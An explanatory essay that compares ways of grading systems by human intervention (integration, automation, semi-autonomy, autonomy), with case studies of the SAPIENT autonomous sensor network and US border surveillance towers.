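# Integration, automation, semi-autonomy and autonomy: grading systems by how much humans intervene during operation

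## What the four grades mean

Systems engineers often sort machines by how much a person has to do while the machine is running. One working scheme has four grades. Integration means connecting separate devices so that they share information, while people still decide and act. Automation means that a machine carries out steps fixed in advance. Semi-autonomy means that it works alone for part of a task, with human intervention planned or required at some points. Autonomy means that it completes a task within a defined scope, adapting to conditions, without human intervention during operation. The scheme is a convenience rather than an agreed standard. Shipping, defence, car making, nuclear power and robotics all use some of its words but define them differently.

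A robot vacuum cleaner can belong to any of the four grades. If a phone app gathers its battery level, a floor map and the reading from a dust sensor in the hall, and the owner checks the app before pressing start, this is integration, because the devices share information but the owner decides. A cleaner that starts at nine every morning and drives the same pattern of stripes is automated. One that finds its own way around chairs and bags is semi-autonomous if somebody still has to pull it out from under the sofa now and then. If it can clean the whole floor, avoid obstacles and return to its dock without help, it is autonomous for that floor.

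The words "for that floor" are part of the grade because the grade depends on the task. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, points out that such a cleaner cannot climb stairs. A person who carries it upstairs is setting up its next task if the task is to clean one floor, but is intervening during the task if the task is to clean the whole house. In the second case, the same cleaner is only semi-autonomous. Antsaklis (2019), in *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels*, makes the general point that a system can count as autonomous for one set of goals and uncertainties but not for another.

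### Why only operation counts

The scheme grades a machine only by how much humans intervene during operation, the period in which it does its job. It excludes design, setup, maintenance and later review, because people are always involved at those stages and no machine would count as autonomous if their work were included. People write the vacuum cleaner's software, choose the battery level at which it returns to its dock, and empty its bin. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015), which deals with factory work, quotes the view that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level" and that the software embodies limits from its designers.

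*Trust and Safety* (2021) reports that SAE, the engineering body behind the best-known scale of driving automation, has a reservation about the word "autonomy". Outside robotics, the word has long meant self-governance, and SAE observed that even a fully automated car falls short of that, since it runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands. The four grades require much less than self-governance. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) illustrates this with the vacuum cleaner, which already vacuums and is autonomous only in that it replaces the owner's direction about when and where to do so.

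Because the grades count only interventions during operation, moving a human decision from operation to setup raises the grade even if the machine gets no better. For example, an owner who draws no-go zones on the cleaner's map beforehand no longer has to fetch it from those areas, so the number of interventions falls even though the owner still decides where the cleaner can go.

In *Automation, Autonomy, and Semi-Autonomy*, a short essay from the University of Illinois, Norris and Patterson (2019) offered a simple definition of how automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous systems relate to one another in robotics. They based this working definition on their own theoretical knowledge and practical experience, and hoped it would "spark further conversation" and help the field towards a standard. They did not include the fourth term, integration, which is understandable because linked devices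 do not decide or act on their own and so sit at the zero point of the scale.

Two months later, Norris and Patterson published a tutorial on testing outdoor robots, *System-Level Testing and Evaluation Plan for Field Robots* (2019), which named disagreement over terminology among the reasons why general test standards did not exist. The tutorial treats semi-autonomous operation and remote operation as one control mode. NIST, the US standards institute, separates them in definitions that appear in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020). Under NIST's definitions, a remote operator continuously steers the vehicle or sets small goals for it, whereas a semi-autonomous vehicle can work alone between interactions with people. A fully autonomous vehicle accomplishes its mission within a defined scope, without human intervention, while adapting to conditions.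 The definition of autonomy at the start of this section is close to NIST's, but NIST's list omits integration and fixed automation and puts two kinds of remote control below semi-autonomy.

### Ten steps, and where the person stands

Grading systems by human involvement is older than this vocabulary. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. According to a later account, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics have complained that the levels do not tell a designer which one to choose, but according to the later account, Sheridan and Verplank never meant them to.

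Three phrases, now common well beyond robotics, summarize such a scale. A person is in the loop when an action cannot happen until that person approves or performs it. A person is on the loop when the system acts unless that person stops it, so the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. People are out of the loop when nobody approves or supervises the individual action.

Sheridan and Verplank's original table was three pages long, and later works usually condense it. The American Bureau of Shipping, which publishes technical guidance for ships, sorted ten condensed steps into its own four levels, and the National Academies reproduce the result. The third column below applies the definitions just given.

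| Step | What the computer does | The person's position | The Bureau's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop | Manual |
| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop | Smart |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop | Smart |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop | Smart |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop | Smart |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop | Semi-autonomy |
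| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Out of the loop | Semi-autonomy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop | Autonomy |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | Out of the loop | Autonomy |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop | Autonomy |

The Bureau's wording differs from the third column. It describes both steps 6 and 7 as "human in the loop", although at step 7 the person learns of the action only afterwards. Anyone who finds that phrase in a specification should check what the system does when the human doesn't respond. A British industry code for uncrewed surface vessels is clearer on this point. Its "directed" vessel acts only on command or with permission, its "delegated" vessel announces an intention and acts unless the operator objects within a certain time, and its "monitored" vessel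 acts and reports while the operator may watch.

The ten steps also measure different things. The early ones describe how far the computer narrows a choice. Steps 5 and 6 depend on who decides that the action goes ahead, and steps 7 and above differ only in what the person is told about it. A machine's place on the scale therefore combines several facts in one number.

### Four functions instead of one number

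In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed grading a system separately on each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. This gives the system a profile of four grades instead of a single rank.

The French certification company Bureau Veritas uses nearly the same four headings in its guidelines for autonomous ships, which the National Academies also summarise. At the degree it calls "human delegated", the system gathers the information, analyses it and initiates the action, but a person has the authority to decide. For example, a ship's radar picks up another vessel, and the computer works out that their courses will cross and proposes a turn to starboard. Once the officer on watch confirms, the ship turns itself. This ship is close to the top of the scale for sensing, analysis and action, but close to the bottom for decision. A buyer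 told only that the ship was "semi-autonomous" would not know which function still needed an officer.

A single system often has functions at different grades. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, described the uncrewed military systems used in Iraq and Afghanistan as generally remote-controlled, with limited automation for functions like take-off and landing. Antsaklis describes the family car as a non-autonomous system with several autonomous functions, including cruise control and anti-lock brakes.

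The ten steps show a difference between Bureau Veritas's two highest degrees that the four functions do not. The two degrees have identical profiles across the four functions, because the system performs every function in both. At the lower degree, the person always hears of the system's decisions and actions, and so has at least a chance of stopping the next one. At the higher degree, the person hears of them only in an emergency.

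### Counting interventions or coping with uncertainty

These scales all grade a system by what the person does, but many control engineers and roboticists judge it by what it can cope with. They call a machine "autonomous" if it can reach its goals when conditions vary in ways that nobody could list beforehand.

Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, gives the test a formal shape. Take a system S, a set of goals G and a set of uncertainties U, meaning the unknowns in the machine and its surroundings that bear on those goals. S is autonomous with respect to G under U if it can achieve every goal in G in the presence of every uncertainty in U, by itself, without external intervention. The level of autonomy is then a product:

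L = M(G) × M(U)

M(G) measures the goals by their number, importance and complexity. M(U) measures the uncertainties by their size, frequency and number. Uncertainty matters because an engineer with perfect knowledge could program every move in advance, and the machine could replay the program without having to cope with anything unexpected. A driverless airport train and a driverless car both carry people from one place to another. The train runs on rails through a space that passengers cannot enter, so its main unknown is how many people get on and off at each station. The car meets pedestrians, bad weather and other drivers who change lanes without warning. If both make the trip unaided, the car has the higher level.

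In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) gives a similar account from computer science. Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment, and divides it into five aspects: perceiving (making sense of ambiguous input), building a model of the surroundings, choosing among goals, planning how to reach them, and adjusting all of this through learning and reasoning. An autonomous machine performs at least one of these.

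The two tests give different results for a thermostat. It switches the heater on when the room reaches a minimum temperature and off when it reaches a maximum, and it may run all winter without anyone touching it. Counting interventions gives zero, the best possible score. Sifakis nevertheless classes the thermostat as automated, not autonomous, because its two-state controller is fully explicit, its goals never change, and a temperature reading needs no interpretation. Antsaklis's formula gives it a low level of autonomy rather than none. The thermostat achieves its one goal under its few uncertainties, so it meets the definition for that goal, but both factors are small and so is their product. Antsaklis says the same of fixed feedback controllers in general, which include thermostats.

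Sources disagree in the same way about whether older machines are autonomous. Robotics Through Science Fiction, a teaching site, calls the fly-ball governor autonomous because it used spinning weights to hold a steam engine at a steady speed without human intervention. The sources agree on what an aircraft autopilot does, but *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) gives it as an example of fixed automation, whereas Antsaklis counts autopilots among the long-running successes of autonomy, beginning with the first one in 1912.

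Recent robotics texts mostly use the uncertainty test to distinguish automation from autonomy. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, writes that automated systems follow clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous data, while autonomous ones make decisions about an unstructured world under uncertainty. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, distinguishes the two by four features, one of which is whether the designer can assume a closed world, where the machine's model already contains everything relevant. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that classical automation shapes the workspace to suit the robot, while designers of autonomous robots assume less about the robots' surroundings. It also treats autonomy as the subset of automation that emphasises active decision making. "Automation" therefore has a wide sense that includes autonomy and a narrow sense,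 used in the four-grade scheme, that refers to a lower grade, and readers have to work out which is meant.

The two tests serve different purposes. The count of interventions helps an employer decide how many people to put on the night shift. An engineer who wants to know whether the machine will still work in a different building needs to know which uncertainties it can handle. The count is a poor substitute for this, because nobody may have intervened simply because conditions were easy or nobody was there to notice a failure. Antsaklis connects the two tests by saying that the more outside help a system needs to reach its goals, the fewer uncertainties it can handle alone. This relation applies to the help a system needs, whereas the help people actually give also depends on how nervous they are, their employer's rules and how many of them are on duty.

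Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, combines both tests by defining the degree of autonomy as the product of three factors: the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the mission, and the non-intervention of human operators. A thermostat gets the maximum score for non-intervention but very low scores for the other two factors. A remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot has a hard mission in a difficult place, but an operator controls it throughout, so its score for non-intervention is close to zero. Both products are low, which seems right. However, the expression is better for reasoning than for measuring, because Sifakis attaches no units to the factors, and Antsaklis concedes that systems with different goals are hard to compare. If one machine scores 2 for goals and 6 for uncertainties, and another scores 4 and 3, both products are 12, but we can infer almost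 nothing about either machine from that.

The four-grade scheme implicitly uses two criteria. Adaptation to conditions separates autonomy from automation, and human intervention separates autonomy from semi-autonomy. A higher grade therefore doesn't always mean less human effort. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck every week is semi-autonomous, one grade above an automated thermostat, but it needs weekly help while the thermostat needs none.

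### Newman's objection

Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, rejects levels of autonomy. Writing for an aviation readership, Newman argues that a machine performs a given task either supervised or unsupervised, with nothing in between. Supervision requires a person who is watching and is both able and willing to intervene. If the person watching cannot intervene, they are only an observer and the operation is autonomous. It is also autonomous if someone could stop the machine but nobody is watching. On this view, autonomy is not a property of the device: "the developer creates automation, and the user grants autonomy".

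"Partial autonomy" then describes a mix of tasks. A drone may take off, navigate, avoid other aircraft and land unsupervised in good weather, while its operator supervises one difficult part of the mission. Each task is wholly supervised or wholly autonomous, and only the mission as a whole appears partially autonomous. Newman still accepts levels of automation, with autonomy as the highest, but rejects the uncertainty test. Newman argues that even a simple system such as a modern lift can run autonomously, because any line between tasks complex enough to count and tasks too simple would be arbitrary.

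This is a stricter test than counting interventions. If an operator watches a whole flight, ready to take over, but never touches the controls, the flight is autonomous by the intervention count but not by Newman's rule. Newman's rule is better here, because watching takes the operator's full attention and someone has to pay for that time.

Another problem with the binary is that it depends on where one task ends and the next begins, which the argument doesn't settle. When the ship proposes a turn and the officer confirms it, Newman could call the lookout and the calculation autonomous and the decision human. But that brings back the division into four functions, and it splits "avoid the collision", which had looked like a single task. The binary also groups approval with veto, since in both cases a person watches and can act. If the officer turns away for a minute, a system that needs approval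 does nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. That difference matters at least as much for safety as the one between supervised and unsupervised operation.

Newman's definition is hardest to apply when the operator falls asleep. It counts an operation as autonomous if someone can act but is not watching, so the machine becomes autonomous when its operator nods off. But Newman also says that autonomy exists only where the user has delegated authority, trusts the machine and accepts liability, and a person who has fallen asleep has delegated nothing. The definition therefore gives conflicting answers in a case where an accident investigator would want one. Newman is right that a grade belongs to a task, and that it depends on what the person on duty is doing as well as on what the manufacturer built, but we can accept both points and still keep the steps between full supervision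 and none.

### Two meanings of "semi-autonomous"

A semi-autonomous machine works alone only some of the time. According to *Semi-autonomous*, an entry in the online Verification Body of Knowledge, roboticists use the word for two arrangements, which differ in what determines when a person takes over. In one, the robot can recognise that it has reached surroundings in which it cannot work, and it requests outside help. In the other, the operator has defined beforehand the points at which the robot gives up control.

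An experimental manipulator at MIT in the late 1970s had handover points set beforehand. The operator stored a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. The computer turned the nut, pulled, and measured the resisting force to check whether the nut was still on the thread. As soon as the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator. A vacuum cleaner that messages its owner when it gets stuck under the sofa is an example of the other kind.

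The two fail differently. A robot that has to request help is only as safe as its ability to detect its own limits, and it will carry on if it misreads its situation. When handover points are set beforehand, safety depends on the operator's foresight, and nobody may be ready if trouble arises between two points. An operator can also plan a day around known handovers, but not around requests for help. In shipping, the American Bureau of Shipping uses "semi-autonomy" in a third sense, for a machine that acts unless vetoed or reports afterwards. Such a machine need never hand over control.

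Zilberstein's definition of a semi-autonomous system covers both robotics meanings. Such a system can operate autonomously under some conditions but may require human intervention to achieve its goals. Zilberstein divides these systems by what their planning software contains. In type I, the system's plans include no human actions. The Curiosity rover on Mars, for example, stops when it meets certain difficulties, such as high resistance in its wheels, reports its status to Earth and waits for engineers to construct a new plan. In type II, the plans include human actions and account for the uncertainty about whether and when people will perform them. A type II vacuum cleaner could text its owner "please move me to floor 2", wait, and continue cleaning upstairs.

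Many machines sold as autonomous are type I by this account. Zilberstein's examples of type I include the Roomba, which the same paper's opening page lists among deployed autonomous systems. A follow-up, *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (2020), holds that "semi-autonomous" better describes the vast majority of the increasingly autonomous systems deployed in space, in service jobs and on the road.

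A machine that depends on people must remain recoverable until they help. Zilberstein calls a state live if the system can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and a dead end if it cannot. A rover in safe mode is in a live state because it keeps its battery charged and its radio working, but it reaches a dead end if the battery goes flat and it has no way to recharge. A semi-autonomous system is strong if it is of type II and always maintains a safe state, assuming that the human will eventually act; all others are weak. The label's usefulness depends on how realistic that assumption is, because people respond late, make mistakes and need time to switch from other tasks. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein address this concern with a formal requirement that whichever party holds control, human or machine,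 must always be able to act competently.

Two measures that Zilberstein takes from earlier research are more informative about a semi-autonomous machine than its grade. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a request for help before performance drops below a set threshold. Bother cost is how often, or for how long, the machine requests help. A vacuum cleaner that needs rescuing once a month and one that needs it every ten minutes are both semi-autonomous, but only the first saves its owner any work.

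## Guarding a site: connected sensors, automatic responses and self-managing sensors

In a building's security control room, integration, the lowest of the four grades, puts alarms, cameras, door controls and badge records on one display. Where these systems are separate, a guard who hears a door alarm has to find the right camera and look up the badge records on another computer. In an article for SecurityInfoWatch, a trade site, the consultant Ray Bernard describes what a guard with an integrated system sees after a breach at a door: the live and recorded video, the last few people who presented a badge, and their photographs. Bernard suggests that staff would otherwise spend 10 or 15 minutes assembling this information. The guard still has to decide whether the pictures show a burglar or a colleague who forgot a code, and then respond.

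That last step can be too slow, as Paripally argues in *Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Physical Security*. Integrated cameras and software can already identify a weapon at an entrance, but by the time the staff have noticed, locked the building and warned the people in it, the weapon may already be inside. Paripally works for Johnson Controls, which sells security systems and so gains if customers agree, but the example is plausible.

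### One alarm at four grades

Suppose a sensor on the loading-bay door of a warehouse trips at two in the morning. An electric lock on the storeroom can stop an intruder from going further in, but it never stops anyone from getting out. The table shows how a system at each of the four grades would handle this alarm. The timings are invented for illustration.

| Grade | Who confirms the alarm | Who chooses the response | Who locks the storeroom | Who can cancel | Illustrative time to lock |
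|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | The guard, from the camera picture | The guard | The guard, with a button on the display | The guard, by not pressing the button or by unlocking later | 60 seconds |
| Automation | Nobody | Whoever wrote the rule, in advance | The system | The guard, but only by unlocking later | 1 second |
| Semi-autonomy | The guard, from evidence that the software gathers | The software proposes and the guard approves | The system, after approval | The guard, by refusing or by unlocking later | 20 seconds |
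| Autonomy | The software | The software, from a list of permitted responses | The system | The software, if new evidence clears the person; a guard can unlock later, but the design does not rely on it | 5 seconds |

In the automated version, a rule locks the storeroom whenever the loading-bay door opens between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., whether a burglar or a cleaner working late opened it. This version is the fastest of the four because it makes no further checks, so a higher grade does not always mean a quicker response.

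The semi-autonomous version turns a camera towards the door, compares the picture with the badge records and proposes to lock the storeroom. If the guard is away from the desk and can't approve this, the storeroom stays open. *Securing Today with Tomorrow's Tech*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, describes a similar division of labour for suspicious packages, in which the software sends a robot to investigate and notifies staff, who oversee the situation.

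A designer could instead put the guard on the loop, so that the lock closes after a ten-second countdown unless the guard stops it. The lock would then close even if the guard were absent, but this design could also be called "semi-autonomous".

Paripally's proposal for the future comes close to the last row. A camera would identify a weapon, zoom in, have the access control system lock the entrance and alert the staff, all without human intervention. But the response follows a fixed rule, which is to lock the door if there is a weapon. Only the recognition involves uncertainty, so it makes sense to grade the analysis as autonomous and the decision as automated.

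### How SAPIENT divides the work

A British project called SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology) took on the watching part of the guard's job. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the funding agency Innovate UK paid for the early work, which began in 2013. Thomas, Marshall and colleagues explain the motive in *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)*. People who monitor screens typically become slower and less likely to notice suspicious events after 20 to 30 minutes, and adding cameras makes the problem worse.

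SAPIENT has two kinds of module. A sensor module contains one type of sensor and the computing power to interpret its data. It also adjusts its own settings, such as a camera's zoom or the direction of a radar beam. A single fusion module, which the project called the high-level decision-making module, combines the sensors' reports and assigns them tasks. Software between the sensor modules and the fusion module carries their messages and stores them in a database.

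Marshall, Faulkner and Mann (2023), in *SAPIENT Interface Control Document*, define the messages. If a person crawls towards a fence at night, the exchange might run as follows:

1. On joining the network, before any intruder appears, each sensor sends a registration message. This lists what it can detect, how large its errors are and which tasks it accepts.
2. Each sensor then sends status reports, at least once a minute, on matters such as its field of view, obstructions and tampering. These show that a sensor with nothing to report is still working.
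3. A thermal camera picks up the crawling person and sends a detection report with a time, a location and a classification, such as "human, crawling", with a confidence level. It does not stream video.
4. The fusion module matches this report with others from a radar and a laser scanner, and checks the person's location against zones that the operator or installer has marked on a map.
5. The fusion module sends a task to a steerable camera, for example to look at that location and take a picture. The camera accepts the task, or rejects it and gives a reason.
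6. The fusion module sends an alert, with the picture, to the operator's display.

A task usually specifies an area to monitor or a type of target, and the sensor sets its own angle, focus and zoom.

Thomas and colleagues call a system "automatic" if it follows a predefined script, and "autonomous" if it optimises some measure or free parameter to determine its action. The fusion module is autonomous in this sense because it compares very many possible task assignments and estimates how much each would improve its information about the threats that matter to the operator.

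For example, suppose a site has two zones, a secure area and an outlying power cabinet, and only two steerable cameras. When an intruder appears at the cabinet, the module turns both cameras there to locate and photograph the person. Meanwhile, the chance that somebody has entered the secure area unseen keeps rising. The module weighs this against its remaining uncertainty about the first intruder, and from time to time it turns one camera back to check the secure area, without a prewritten rule for when to do so.

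Like the uncertainty test, this definition concerns how the machine selects an action. It does not mention people, so a system that optimised its plan and then waited for a guard to approve every step would count as autonomous, though it would be semi-autonomous under the four grades. SAPIENT's management of its own sensors is autonomous under both this definition and the four grades, because the module works out the assignments and issues them without approval.

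Two features of the design are harder to grade. One is the operator's map of zones and priorities. It counts as setup if an installer draws it once, like the no-go zones on the vacuum cleaner's map. But a guard can also change it during an attack, which is an intervention during operation. If nobody supplies a map, the fusion module uses a standard configuration that protects a given boundary.

The other is permission, which some sensor modes require. For example, a laser scanner may have to send a request before it starts a detailed three-dimensional scan. The fusion module can deny the request and specify that the scanner may try again in ten seconds. Both parties are machines, although the arrangement resembles semi-autonomy. The phrase "requires permission" in a sensor's specification therefore does not establish that a person is in the loop.

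### What the trials tested

In September 2015 the project team set up thirteen sensors, built by different organisations, around a fenced enclosure that held four shipping containers. The sensors were four radars, four laser scanners, three thermal imagers and two steerable cameras. Most covered the strip just outside the fence. Thomas and colleagues accept that a real site would be unlikely to have so much overlap, but they wanted to study how to combine reports from different kinds of sensor. The containers blocked part of the view, so neither steerable camera could see the whole area.

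Live actors and vehicles played out three increasingly complex scenarios. In the first, people and vehicles moved about harmlessly outside the alert zones before one person approached the fence and behaved suspiciously. In the second, the sensors acted by themselves. A camera followed a walking person, a radar steered its beam, and a laser scanner switched modes to examine a dropped object.

The third was a simultaneous attack on both sides of the enclosure, which can defeat a guard who is busy with a diversion. The attackers also disabled or tampered with a radar, a laser scanner and a thermal imager, leaving one whole side of the fence uncovered. All three sensors reported the tampering. The fusion module then turned a steerable camera and another radar towards the gap, and occasionally turned them back to check the site entrance. Thomas and colleagues describe turning them away from the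 gap as a "calculated risk".

According to Dstl's *Plug and play autonomous sensors*, the system used one sensor's report to direct another, combined reports, assigned tasks, passed a target from sensor to sensor, and compensated for damaged equipment, all without human control. The operator received a map, a ranked list of alerts and snapshots, and had to judge this information and organise a response. The system had no means of stopping an intruder. Surveillance of the site was therefore autonomous, but guarding it still depended on people.

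sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) claims that these demonstrations "comprehensively validated" the system's ability to run without a human constantly at the controls. This goes too far. Thomas and colleagues present the event as a qualitative assessment, and they neither sought nor gathered performance metrics. They do give a few readings from single moments. One thermal imager was 100% confident that two crawling figures were human, and a radar scored a pedestrian 0.9 as a pedestrian and −1.0 as a vehicle. Such readings cannot tell us how many intruders the system would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. The team did not record the steerable cameras' output, so they could not reconstruct what those cameras had done. Nor did they compare the system with guards watching ordinary screens, although relieving those guards was the purpose of the project.

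The missing false-alarm rate matters because some SAPIENT sensors reported detections at confidence levels as low as 20%, whereas designers usually set the threshold at 50%. The fusion module could discard a doubtful report if no other sensor supported it. The lower threshold should help the system catch faint signs of an intruder, but it works best where several sensors cover the same ground, as they did in this demonstration. Where only one sensor covers an area, the module can't check a weak report against others.

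*Towards an autonomous sensor architecture for persistent area protection* (Thomas, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) describes a second demonstration, in conditions closer to ordinary ones. It covered a larger, semi-urban area, added acoustic and seismic sensors, and included much activity that the organisers did not control. In September 2018 the technology went to Montreal for a three-week military experiment with more than 80 Canadian troops. *Streets ahead* (2018), a British government news story, reports that the sensors decided for themselves what to monitor and how, and flagged dangers to soldiers. Like the guards, the soldiers received information and acted on it themselves.

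### From demonstrator to counter-drone standard

The Ministry of Defence later adopted SAPIENT's messages as its standard for counter-drone technology, in 2019 according to sUAS News. The messages are now a public specification called BSI Flex 335, and the British standards body has published a second version (BSI, 2024). Any manufacturer can use the specification to build a sensor that connects to another company's fusion module.

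NATO tested the SAPIENT interface at a counter-drone exercise in November 2021. *NATO trials Dstl standard for counter-drone systems* reports more than 70 connections between systems, including 17 sensor modules linked to 7 decision-making modules. Some of the links needed no integration time. sUAS News reports 31 sensor modules and 13 decision-making modules for one of the exercises held between 2021 and 2023. These are SAPIENT's best figures, and they all measure integration. They show that equipment from different companies could exchange messages, but not how well it detected drones or how many decisions it left to people.

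In September 2023, NATO planned to make SAPIENT a formal standardisation agreement, which 14 countries would have to approve (Savage, 2023, *NATO to adopt SAPIENT as C-UAS standard*). By November 2026, Dstl's guidance page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, described NATO as taking the more modest step of adopting it as the basis of a standard recommendation.

Armed forces have also used SAPIENT outside exercises. Dutch forces intercepted many unauthorised drones with SAPIENT-compliant equipment at the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, according to the British government's *Security breach averted* (2025). At a NATO evaluation event in Romania in April 2026, a counter-drone system used SAPIENT interfaces to combine radar, cameras and other sensors from several suppliers into one picture for its operators (Defence Online, 2026).

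Counter-drone work also led Dstl to add "effectors" to the SAPIENT interface in December 2021. These are devices that act on a target, such as a radio jammer. Marshall and colleagues expect the fusion module to generate most tasks by itself, but they let an operator overrule it, for example when a task involves an effector and human control "may be necessary". The word "may" leaves the choice to whoever builds the system. One installation could require an officer to approve every use of a jammer while another lets the fusion module switch it on, and both could comply with the standard. The account of the Hague summit credits the standard with coordinating the defences but does not identify who, if anyone, approved each interception.

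### Does integration belong on the scale?

According to Dstl's guidance page, the standard defines what information components exchange but not how they operate internally. A simple door alarm can therefore join a SAPIENT network alongside a camera that tracks people on its own. Integration concerns how the parts connect, whereas automation, semi-autonomy and autonomy concern who decides. A control room that showed every camera, door and alarm on one display but left each decision to the guards would be highly integrated and entirely human-run. A porch light with a motion detector is automated but isn't connected to any other device.

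This leads to an objection to the four-grade scheme, which is that integration is a precondition for the other grades and not a grade itself. The warehouse example supports this objection, since the storeroom lock cannot respond to the loading-bay sensor without a signal from it. Similarly, Paripally's camera is no use without a link to the door.

The objection is mostly right, but "precondition" has to be read narrowly, because an automatic response requires only the link it uses. One wire from the door sensor to the storeroom lock is enough, and the building may have no shared display. More integration also does not necessarily prepare a system for more autonomy. A traditional control room streams raw video from every camera, whereas SAPIENT, which is more autonomous, shares less data because its sensors send short reports and supply a picture only on request.

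In SAPIENT, the sensors' autonomy also made them easier to integrate. Because each sensor interprets its own data, the fusion module does not have to handle raw radar returns or laser measurements, and very different sensors can use the same few messages. The drawback is that sophisticated processing often works better when it is closely tied to a particular sensor, and the fusion module has less information without the raw data. Thomas and colleagues judged the resulting accuracy acceptable, though without measurements to support that.

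Bernard's guard no longer spends 10 or 15 minutes gathering video and badge records. This is a reason to keep integration on the scale, because a machine has taken over part of the work of acquiring information, the first of the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed to grade separately. But the display does this by following a rule that shows a particular camera when a particular door's alarm sounds, which is a small piece of automation. Bernard distinguishes links that often just pass data from one system to another from software that analyses data across several systems. Without the rules and the analysis, integration only connects systems and makes no decisions.

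The bottom grade would therefore be better named "manual", with integration recorded separately. A guard with three unconnected screens and a guard with one combined display make the same decisions, so a scale of human intervention should rank them together, even though the combined display makes the work much easier. "Integration" is still useful shorthand for a system that is connected but run by humans, which is how the four-grade scheme uses it. The term becomes a problem when a buyer takes a long list of compatible sensors as evidence that the system needs fewer guards.

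## Border surveillance towers: a law that defines "autonomous"

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol, watches parts of the US border from towers that carry cameras and often radar. The towers do much the same job as the sensors around SAPIENT's test enclosure, and people still have to respond to what they find. Since July 2025, an Act of Congress has defined "autonomous" for these towers and tied some of their funding to that definition.

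### From watched screens to towers that classify

The immigration service launched the Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System in 1997. It combined towers, sensors and databases but left people to interpret the data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that campaigns against the towers, quotes the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, who found that the system yielded few apprehensions for the number of detections and "consumed valuable staff time to perform video analysis or investigate sensor alerts".

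In 2006 Texas governor Rick Perry spent $5 million on border cameras and invited the public to monitor the pictures online. According to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*, traffic to the website fell steadily over the next three years because miles of empty border are not very interesting to watch.

The federal government was meanwhile working on SBInet, a "virtual wall" of linked radars, sensors and cameras. Axios' *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"* (2023) describes it as a $1 billion initiative to cover 700 miles. SBInet was mainly an attempt at integration, but even that proved too hard, and Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, cancelled it in 2011. *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026, Associated Press) reports that by then it had run over budget, fallen behind schedule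 and suffered technical glitches.

CBP then drew up a smaller plan for Arizona, estimated to cost $1.5 billion over ten years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned that CBP lacked key information and had put the plan at risk, according to Defense Daily's *CBP's New Arizona Border Technology Plan at Risk, GAO Warns*. Elbit Systems of America, a subsidiary of an Israeli defence company, built Integrated Fixed Towers in Arizona. Coda Story reported 48 of these towers across the southwest border. Towers of this type combine video, infrared and radar, and have a range of about 8 miles. CBP also had remote video towers, which carry cameras and a spotlight.

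Anduril supplied towers that do part of the watching. The Pulitzer Center dates the first autonomous towers to 2018, and GAO dates Anduril's contract to 2020. CBP had 60 of these Autonomous Surveillance Towers when it gave them their own line in the budget, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Makes Autonomous Surveillance Tower a Program of Record*. Their software, Lattice, detects, identifies and tracks people and vehicles. The cameras rotate 360 degrees and can detect a person 2.8 kilometres away, according to Privacy International's *Anduril surveillance towers line up along US-Mexico border*. The software alerts an agent when it finds something suspicious, so the agent no longer has to watch the screen between alerts.

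In March 2026, a competitor, General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), unveiled a tower that also recognises images on the spot. It therefore doesn't have to send full-quality video to human monitors, so it can use a satellite link, which has less capacity than the microwave links of older towers.

### One programme, 2,300 towers

In March 2022 the Department of Homeland Security merged the Autonomous Surveillance Towers, the Integrated Fixed Towers and two sets of remote video towers into one programme, called Integrated Surveillance Towers. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (9 June 2026) was the source for news coverage that July of a plan to nearly triple the number of towers. The report gives two figures for the towers already in place, 803 and 830. EFF's July article repeated 830, but 803 is probably right. CBP officials plan to add 1,497 towers to reach about 2,300 by March 2034,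 and 803 plus 1,497 is exactly 2,300.

The plan grew quickly from an earlier "notional" target of 350 towers, which was fewer than the programme already had. GAO found that the programme had operated since 2022 without an approved baseline, the cost, schedule and performance goals the department uses to judge a large purchase. CBP officials blamed this on fluctuating funds and instructions to buy autonomous towers. They proposed to base the goals on the final number of towers and the completion date, and to adjust the types of tower along the way.

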